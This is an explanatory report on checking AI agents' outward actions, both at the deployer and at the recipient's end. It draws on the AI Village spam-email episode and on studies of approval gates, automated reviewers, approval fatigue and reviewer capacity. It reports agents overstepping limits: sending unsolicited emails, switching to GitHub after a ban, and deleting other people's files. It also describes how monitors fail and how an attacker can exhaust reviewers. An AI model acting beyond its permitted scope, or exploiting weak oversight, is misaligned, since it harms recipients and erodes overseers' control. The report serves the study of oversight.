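# Checking AI agents before they act or where their actions land

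## What does it mean to check an AI agent at its origin or at the point of impact?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and taking actions through software tools. Depending on the tools, it may edit code, fill in web forms, send email or spend money. Many of these actions reach people who never chose to deal with an agent. The actions can be checked in two places. Oversight at the origin means those who built or run the agent check its actions before or while it acts, for instance by having a person approve each one. Oversight at the point of impact means the people and systems on the receiving end, or services working for them, screen, limit, refuse or reverse what arrives. A small, well-documented episode from December 2025 involved both.

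### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Models from several companies share a group chat and work towards goals that Sage's staff set. Each model has its own computer, internet connection and Google Workspace account. On 22 December 2025 Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes his full message.

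The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. On the first day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sent twenty-four. By Christmas Day the total had reached 157 acts. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a summary that another Claude model wrote for the project's website, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The summary includes one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

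On Christmas Day Opus emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go and of UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the internet. Pike posted the email with a furious reply. The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025) then reconstructed the sequence from the project's public transcripts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which exposes the author's email. Over several short sessions, it used Gmail's web page to fill in the recipient, the subject and six paragraphs of praise. The log entries span six minutes. The agent clicked send and confirmed that the count in the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59, but no step in the routine considered whether Pike would want the email.

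Other recipients objected too. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied "Stop," and the developer Dan Abramov wrote back that spamming people was not kind.

Sage already had some warning. In November 2025, Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* described how four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison thought this account missed the point. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them send unsolicited email to real people "without any human review". He thought a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

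Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not yet worked out what to do about it. The agents had email accounts because the project tests how well they manage real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event. In the same reply, quoted in Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Binksmith called it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. He guessed that the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but conceded that a rule should probably have come sooner. On 26 December he told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. About half an hour later he extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, because the agents had begun preparing those instead.

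Willison first thought an instruction was a poor remedy because Sage could simply switch off the mail accounts. He then realized that the agents had free use of a computer with a browser, so nothing would have stopped them from registering a webmail account elsewhere. Removing a tool prevents an action only if no other tool can achieve the same result, and an agent with a web browser can usually find another way. An instruction covers every route, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

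### The path from instruction to recipient

Sage was the deployer of the agent that emailed Pike. A deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and gives it access to tools. Anthropic was the developer, the company that trained the model inside the agent. People easily confuse the two. Willison saw comments from readers who were angry at Anthropic because the email bore the model's name, although the company had no part in running the experiment. Pike was a recipient, which is a person, organisation or system that an agent acts upon but that did not deploy it. An outward action is one whose effects fall on someone other than the deployer. The email was an outward action, but the guide to "consent-centric kindness" that the agents wrote for themselves after the ban was not.

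The emails began with Binksmith's instruction, and he could have prevented them at that point by choosing another goal or forbidding unsolicited contact. He knew the purpose of the exercise and, after November, had reason to expect the agents to send email. But he could not have known that Pike would receive one, because the agents had not yet picked their recipients.

The instruction then reached the model, which the developer had influenced months earlier in training. A developer can train a model to decline to send bulk unsolicited mail, or to ask before writing to strangers. But it has to choose this behaviour for all its customers at once, and Anthropic would not have known about this week's goal or about Pike.

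The model produces text, and other software turns that text into an action. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) describes the mechanism. The model receives a prompt with a description of its situation, its own notes and the latest events. It answers in a fixed format with a proposed tool call, such as typing certain words or clicking at certain coordinates. Sage's server carries out the call, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. Until the server acts, the outside world is unaffected and the deployer can still block the action. However, the deployer can see exactly what the proposed call is and still learn little from it. In Pike's case, the step that mattered was one mouse click among a great many. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), a study of how agent systems record and control what they do, argues that asking a person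 to approve every click defeats the purpose of delegating. It would place the check according to what a step means, just before a submission that is hard to reverse. A person or a piece of software then has to recognise which click makes that submission.

A natural place for human review is an approval gate, where the agent pauses until someone allows or refuses the proposed action. AI Village had no such gate for email in December but has since added one. Before contacting people or posting on websites meant for people, an agent must file a request with the recipient and content. Sage's staff approve it only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to AI systems outside the project need no approval. The staff know the goal, the recipient and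 the wording, but they still have to guess whether the recipient will be pleased.

The gate also depends on the agent's cooperation. The agent must file the request itself, and a refusal only prompts it not to go ahead, without disabling the browser. A gate inside the server would not need the agent's cooperation, but it would again face the problem of identifying the right click. Deployers can also replace the person at the gate with an automated reviewer, a separate model or rule that allows or blocks actions. Passing a doubtful case from this reviewer to a human is called escalation.

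After the click, the message passed from Sage to an intermediary, a service between deployer and recipient. Here it was a mail provider, but in other cases it is a bank, a code host or a package registry (a public store of software components). Gmail could have refused the message or slowed the account down, but Google allows a Workspace account up to 2,000 messages a day, and Haiku's tally for 23 December was 31. A mail provider can compare a message with traffic from many other senders, which Sage could not do, but it cannot see the instruction behind the message. These notes were also polite, individually written and few.

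Pike came last, and he could delete the email, block the sender or complain. He could be certain that the message was unwelcome, which everyone before him could only guess, but only after he had read it. Willison could trace the whole affair in a day because the email included the project's name and a statement that it came from an AI system, and because Sage publishes its transcripts. Shi and DiFranzo point out, however, that a person affected by an agent may have no access to its records, and without notice or some identifier for the action cannot even find out where to object.

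### Why an intermediary can belong to the recipient's side

Pike did not run the mail server that accepted the message, and most recipients online rely on services that they neither own nor control. It still makes sense to count a filter at a large mail company as the recipient's defence, because of how email is designed. RFC Editor's *RFC 5598* (2009), a technical description of how internet mail works, treats it as a core requirement that people can write to each other without prior arrangement between their mail systems. Messages from strangers therefore arrive by default, and someone at the receiving end has to sort them. The document calls the service that submits a message for its author the "originator" and the service that makes the final delivery the "receiver". The receiver may filter messages and enforce other policies just before or after delivery.

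A filter on the recipient's side works whether or not the agent's deployer cooperates. It applies equally to careful, careless and criminal deployers, and the recipient or the recipient's provider can change its rules without asking any of them. An approval gate has none of these properties, since it exists only where a deployer has chosen to build it. Whether an intermediary checks at the origin or at the point of impact therefore depends more on whom it acts for than on who owns the machines. Google does both, carrying outgoing mail for some customers and filtering incoming mail for others.

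Some cases are mixed. RFC 5598 describes the originator as having a "dual allegiance", to the author and to the operator of the mail system whose rules the message must meet. Google's daily limit is also mixed, because it applies to the sender's own account before the message leaves, but the sender cannot lift it.

### Preventing, detecting and undoing harm

A check can prevent a harmful action, detect it afterwards, or help to undo it, and both the deployer and the recipient can do any of these. A deployer can hold an agent's email before it is sent, find it later in the logs, or send an apology. A recipient's mail service can reject the email, and the recipient can report it afterwards. In AI Village, detection came largely from recipients' complaints, and the deployer then prevented similar actions.

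Prevention matters more when an action is harder to undo. Restoring an earlier version of a file undoes most of the damage from a bad edit, but a message cannot be undone once someone has read it. Shi and DiFranzo note that both situations can occur together, as when a team rolls back its code but a notification the agent sent stays public. They also warn that human review of a coding agent's work often happens when the agent submits its finished change, which is too late if its tests have already called an outside service. A deployer may assume such work is internal and discover only afterwards that part of it reached outside systems.

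Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which of these controls a reader could identify. Forty clearly described the tools an agent uses to act, and 37 clearly described the records it leaves. Only six made clear where a check came before a consequential action, two described a way to recover from a mistake, and one described a way for people to challenge what had happened. One person coded the sample, which was chosen for its detail. The counts cover only what organisations publish, so unpublished controls may well exist. The imbalance still matters for recipients because, as Shi and DiFranzo observe, the person who needs a remedy may not be the person who granted permission.

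Any check makes two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that the check lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it stops or passes to a person. If a gate had approved the note to Pike, that would have been a miss. Holding back the note to the chair caner, who answered warmly, would have been a false alarm. Tightening a check usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Both labels also depend on a judgement about harm, and here the parties disagreed, since Binksmith considered the emails a slight burden and Pike plainly did not.

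### The question in dispute

People disagree about which side should do most of the checking when an agent acts on outsiders, and they have proposed three broad answers.

One way to check an agent at its origin is to have a person approve every outward action. Willison takes this position for messages to strangers. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal on liability for harm done by agents, extends it well beyond email. It would require an agent to describe its plan and get confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Supporters can argue that the deployer chose to run the agent and is the only party able to stop an action before it leaves. Critics worry that approval slows agents down and that reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue.

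Another answer is to rely on recipients' defences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that organisations refuse any unregistered agent, much as a bank turns away a customer whose identity it cannot verify. An organisation could adopt this rule without waiting for others, and each one that did so would add to the pressure on deployers to register. The wider argument for defences at the receiving end is that recipients must protect themselves anyway against people who will never install a gate. The objection is that the recipient did not ask for the agent and gains nothing from the work of keeping it out. A large company can run a registry check, but a programmer with a public email address cannot be expected to do the same.

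The remaining answer is to use both kinds of check, depending on the type of action. Shi and DiFranzo lean toward this approach. They would leave minor, reversible steps to automated checks and save human attention for actions that are consequential, uncertain or hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the one who delegated the task. They also want those people to be able to get mistakes corrected afterwards. But the deployer usually decides which actions count as minor, rather than the people affected, such as the recipient of an email.

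## How often do human approvers stop a harmful action?

An approval gate protects outsiders only if the person at the gate refuses harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes an experiment on how often people do so. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to show the user a permission prompt by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic was about to replace these prompts on its Pro, Max and Team plans with an automated reviewer called auto mode, and wanted to know whether the reviewer was at least as safe as a typical user.

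### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

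The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. These counts imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. If either could have vetoed each command, 943 would have been stopped instead of 937, so the human check would have added almost nothing to the automated one.

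The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have worked faster and less carefully from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by details of the experiment's design. It is less clear how well the result applies to other settings. Testers in a throwaway environment lose nothing if a command deletes the database, so developers protecting a live one may read more carefully. The experiment also didn't include messages or payments to outsiders. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but the email to Rob Pike looked like a pleasant thank-you note.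 The results include no false-alarm rate for either side, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### The 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

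The approval rate alone can't show how well people catch dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The 3% of prompts that people refused can't all be counted as catches either, since people also refuse harmless commands when they would rather do the job another way. The planted command is better evidence because the researchers knew in advance whether it should be approved.

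Many people switch the approval prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions ran on automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

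Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

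This comparison covers real work, which the experiment did not, but it is weaker evidence that the reviewer caused the difference. In the experiment, the tester and the reviewer judged the same commands. Here, users could choose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there would look lower even if the reviewer had prevented nothing.

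### Experiments with messages, payments and deceptive agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested actions closer to those that affect outsiders. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and 94% of the necessary ones.

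Participants' decisions depended heavily on what the agent proposed. About a third approved an unrequested $12 insurance policy or a $25 lounge pass, and a fifth let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling. But 30 of the 34 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, which would have cost the user nothing but taken up a stranger's time. This pattern is consistent with approvers protecting themselves better than they protect third parties. However, many participants may have found the call useful, and none had real money at stake.

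People did much worse when they were not asked to decide. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a general notice at the start, participants spotted something odd in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. The alert helped most where people could easily check the output. Detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the rest.

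People also don't always know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available tests. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were checking finished work rather than granting permission, but a deployer who asks approvers whether they are being careful would face the same problem.

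### Why people approve what they should refuse

Attention fades with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, cites earlier research that found this effect in people's responses to security warnings. Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2017 study of electronic reminders for clinicians, who became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit.

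Approvers habituate more when real alarms are rare, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned, correctly, that the next one is almost certainly harmless too. This may partly explain why Yan's participants stopped about 60% of overreach while Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the drop from 50% to 9% suggests that an occasional real alarm will not keep an approver alert for long.

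People also come to trust a capable agent even when it makes mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

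Most approvers are also trying to get something done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time. Approving a request is usually the quickest way back to the goal. One of Li and colleagues' participants said they had noticed no risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". An approver can therefore let a harmful action through without being lazy or foolish, which bears on whether they should take the blame for it.

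### How well automated reviewers do

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic's version does not review read-only actions or edits inside the project. Most other actions go through a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a second pass reasons through the same material before deciding. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

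In the March tests, this design had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic warned at the time that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August experiment is consistent with this warning, because it compared the reviewer with ordinary approvers rather than careful ones.

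Outside firms tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid instructions in the material that agents read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

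Automated reviewers did far worse at catching a different kind of mistake, actions that go beyond the permitted scope. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on routine operations work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised ones. In one example, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer allowed it.

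Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. Switching to a stronger model did not consistently improve results.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's 89%. Its planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas deleting an old file is harmful only if the file belongs to someone else. For outward actions, a reviewer could probably enforce Binksmith's eventual rule against emailing anyone who had not written first, but would have had little basis for blocking such emails before he stated it. The limits of automated review matter more now that fewer people see approval prompts. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default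 on every plan.

### Can better requests make approval work?

Defenders of human approval can reply that most of these people were given poorly designed prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Deployers could ask for approval less often, ask about whole plans, or show what an action would do.

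The simplest change is to ask for approval less often. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that asks when an action is irreversible, potentially harmful or likely to affect other people, but not for routine clicks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a simulation in which sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the outcome less safe. Yan's experiment is less encouraging. For 44 participants, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven that went beyond the task. They still approved 46% of those seven, no better than the people who saw all 18 requests. Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the agent ask them, and then approved two-thirds of the actions beyond the task that it asked about. The sessions took only about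 11 minutes, so fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

The main evidence for reviewing plans is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently do engage with plans, perhaps because a plan describes the result they care about in ordinary language. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans to see how many users would find them. The figure therefore has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate for permission requests, because nobody knows how many of the plans deserved rejection.

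A plan also omits decisions the agent makes later. Binksmith could have approved a plan to send thank-you emails before any agent had chosen Pike as a recipient. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Treating a plan this way makes it easier to miss when the agent later departs from it.

The evidence is better for showing approvers an action's consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent built a file from the raw invoices and asked to send it. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so the request did not reveal the problem. Each volunteer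 used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

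Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the consequence was uncertain because only 20 people used each display. People using the best display still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as those using the plain prompt. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them more reason to keep looking than ordinary approvers have.

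A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent leaves of its work and tested it with 12 people. People found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display.

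Still, people heed some warnings. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt reported on more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but no more than about a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings. One plausible reason is that certificate warnings often concerned harmless sites. If so, a deployer that wants approvers to take requests seriously has to make sure that a good share of the requests deserve serious attention, because better wording alone won't be enough.

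Deployers can also test their own approvers instead of relying on averages from other experiments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, much as Anthropic did, and giving approvers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest that the approver should not be the person who benefits if the action goes ahead. For agents that contact outsiders, the planted cases would need to include unwelcome messages as well as dangerous commands. Someone would have to decide which messages count as unwelcome, preferably after asking the kind of people who would receive them.

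## How many actions can human reviewers handle?

Even if every approver read every request with care, a deployer would still need enough approvers to keep up. The number depends on four quantities:

Reviewers needed = (actions per day × share escalated × minutes per review) ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

Consider a company with 500 agents that each take 40 outward actions a day, or 20,000 actions altogether. Spending 45 seconds reviewing each one takes 250 hours a day. A reviewer with six productive hours a day can review 480 actions, so the company needs about 42 reviewers. If the company escalates only 5% of the actions to reviewers, the work falls to 12.5 hours a day, which takes about two reviewers.

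These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median review took 16 seconds with the plainest display and 33 seconds with the best one. If this company reviewed everything, switching from the plainest display to the best would increase the number of reviewers it needs from about 15 to about 31. Even 45 seconds may be too little for someone who moves between hundreds of agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a supervisor has to keep a mental model of a large and varied stream of information, and a reviewer who sees each agent only occasionally has to rebuild that model every time.

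Most actions are harmless, so the share escalated depends mostly on false alarms. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its automated reviewer, human reviewers would receive about 80 harmless requests a day, or one hour of work. At the rates of 10% to 37% that Yang and colleagues found, they would receive 2,000 to 7,400, enough work for four to 15 full-time staff. A deployer can therefore greatly reduce human review by using an automated reviewer that rarely flags harmless actions, provided it still flags the harmful ones.

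### How many agents does one person supervise?

Published figures mostly count the agents a person runs at once, not the actions that person checks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of activity on OpenAI's Codex in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never ran more than one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile had agents do about 71 hours of work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

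By December the highest numbers were larger. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's coding product Kiro, said in an interview for *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that a single engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once. If each agent took 40 outward actions a day, checking each action for 45 seconds would take the engineer 25 hours. The real number of outward actions is probably lower, because coding agents do much of their work inside the company's own systems. Still, nobody runs 50 agents by approving each step, and Kam described the engineer's job as arranging the work so that each agent can run "with as little interruption as possible".

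Anthropic's staff already have trouble keeping up with their agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds, from the same research, that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input, and that the share of sessions employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The waiting figure doesn't separate approvals from other input, such as answers to questions. OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic also sell agents and use them far more than most companies do, so their figures describe extreme rather than average use.

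Better tools can let one person run more agents without improving that person's control over them. *ParallelPilot* (2026) had 16 people test an interface for supervising several coding agents. They finished more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them, but the researchers found no improvement in control. Participants knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it, and some felt less familiar with the code than before.

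### What happens when reviewers fall behind?

The two reviewers in the 5% example are not quite enough. They have 12 productive hours a day for 12.5 hours of work, so the backlog grows by half an hour every day. Adding a third reviewer stops that growth by reducing the load, the share of available time that incoming work fills, to 69%.

Queues also form well below full load, because requests arrive irregularly. For a single reviewer, the standard formula for the average wait before a review begins is:

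Average wait = time per review × load ÷ (1 − load)

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that the reviewer takes requests in order. If reviews average 45 seconds, a request waits three minutes on average at 80% load (64 requests an hour) and just over 14 minutes at 95% load (76 an hour). So 19% more work makes the wait almost five times as long. At 99% load, the average wait is 74 minutes. Waits are shorter when several reviewers share one queue, and longer when requests arrive in bursts, for example because many agents start on the same schedule.

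An agent that pauses at an approval gate usually stops sending new requests, which keeps the queue from growing indefinitely. But the agent sits idle while it waits, so the deployer has a reason to hurry the reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes three possible outcomes if a person reviews every action equally thoroughly: reviewers start to skim, the queue stalls, or the team weakens the gate. A stalled queue is easy to notice because work stops. When reviewers skim, the queue keeps moving, and the deployer may conclude that it has enough staff.

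*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. Automation bias and approval fatigue then set in, and the report warns that saturation can persist for a long time before any failure reveals it.

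*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, assumes that reviewers can examine what they approve, however much there is. If the volume stays above their capacity, a company may have a person approve every output and still get very little protection.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

The staffing formula treats a reviewer's last decision of the day as just as good as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan drops this assumption. The model gives the reviewer a capacity, which is the number of requests they can handle before they begin to tire. Up to that point they catch every dangerous action. Beyond it, their reliability, meaning the probability that they catch one, is:

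Reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (load − capacity)

Load here means the number of requests the reviewer has received so far, not a share of working time. With a capacity of 25, reliability at the 40th request is 1 − 0.02 × 15, or 70%. It falls to 1 − 0.02 × 40, or 20%, at the 65th request and remains at 20% for later requests.

Turan applied this model to 125 coding actions that a language model or fixed rules had scored for risk. An automated guard allowed the actions below a chosen score and escalated the rest. Dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated too few, because it allowed them itself, and also when it escalated too many, because the tired reviewer allowed them.

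| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer is at the lowest reliability for about the last 60. The guard does better by deciding some cases itself, even though it sometimes gets them wrong.

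This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. That assumption produces the result. If reliability stayed constant, escalating more actions could never let more danger through, because a reviewer might catch a dangerous action that the guard would otherwise have allowed. The curve also leaves out any recovery from taking breaks. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan had also labelled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, so 64% is a poor target for a deployer whose agents rarely do anything dangerous. The model is useful for showing that extra requests can make a reviewer worse at judging the ones that matter, but not for finding the point where that begins.

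Attackers can exploit the same mechanism. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear out the reviewer. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100. In both cases, Turan assumed that the malicious action reached the reviewer, but a more permissive guard might not escalate it. A large group of busy agents could also wear out a reviewer without any attacker.

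Deployers need to measure their own reviewers' limits. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they catch planted errors. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or wait for more reviewers. The catch rate for planted errors is probably the most informative of these measures. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, so deployers can't tell from the time spent on a request whether the review was any good. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving people plenty of time to judge past cases, then comparing those judgements with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

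### What can deployers leave unreviewed?

A deployer with a few agents can review every message to a stranger, as Sage now does. One with many agents has to leave some outward actions unreviewed. The share of harmful actions it stops is then the share that reaches a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer refuses. If a filter sends reviewers 80% of harmful actions and they refuse 60% of those, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, the deployer stops 48%.

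The most common proposal is to rank actions by what is at stake. Kam's team does something similar with product decisions, giving extra scrutiny to "one-way doors", which are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At 45 seconds each, reviewing a million calls would take 12,500 hours, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would take 100. However, a Claude model classified the calls, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Ranking would also save less time on outward actions, since Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

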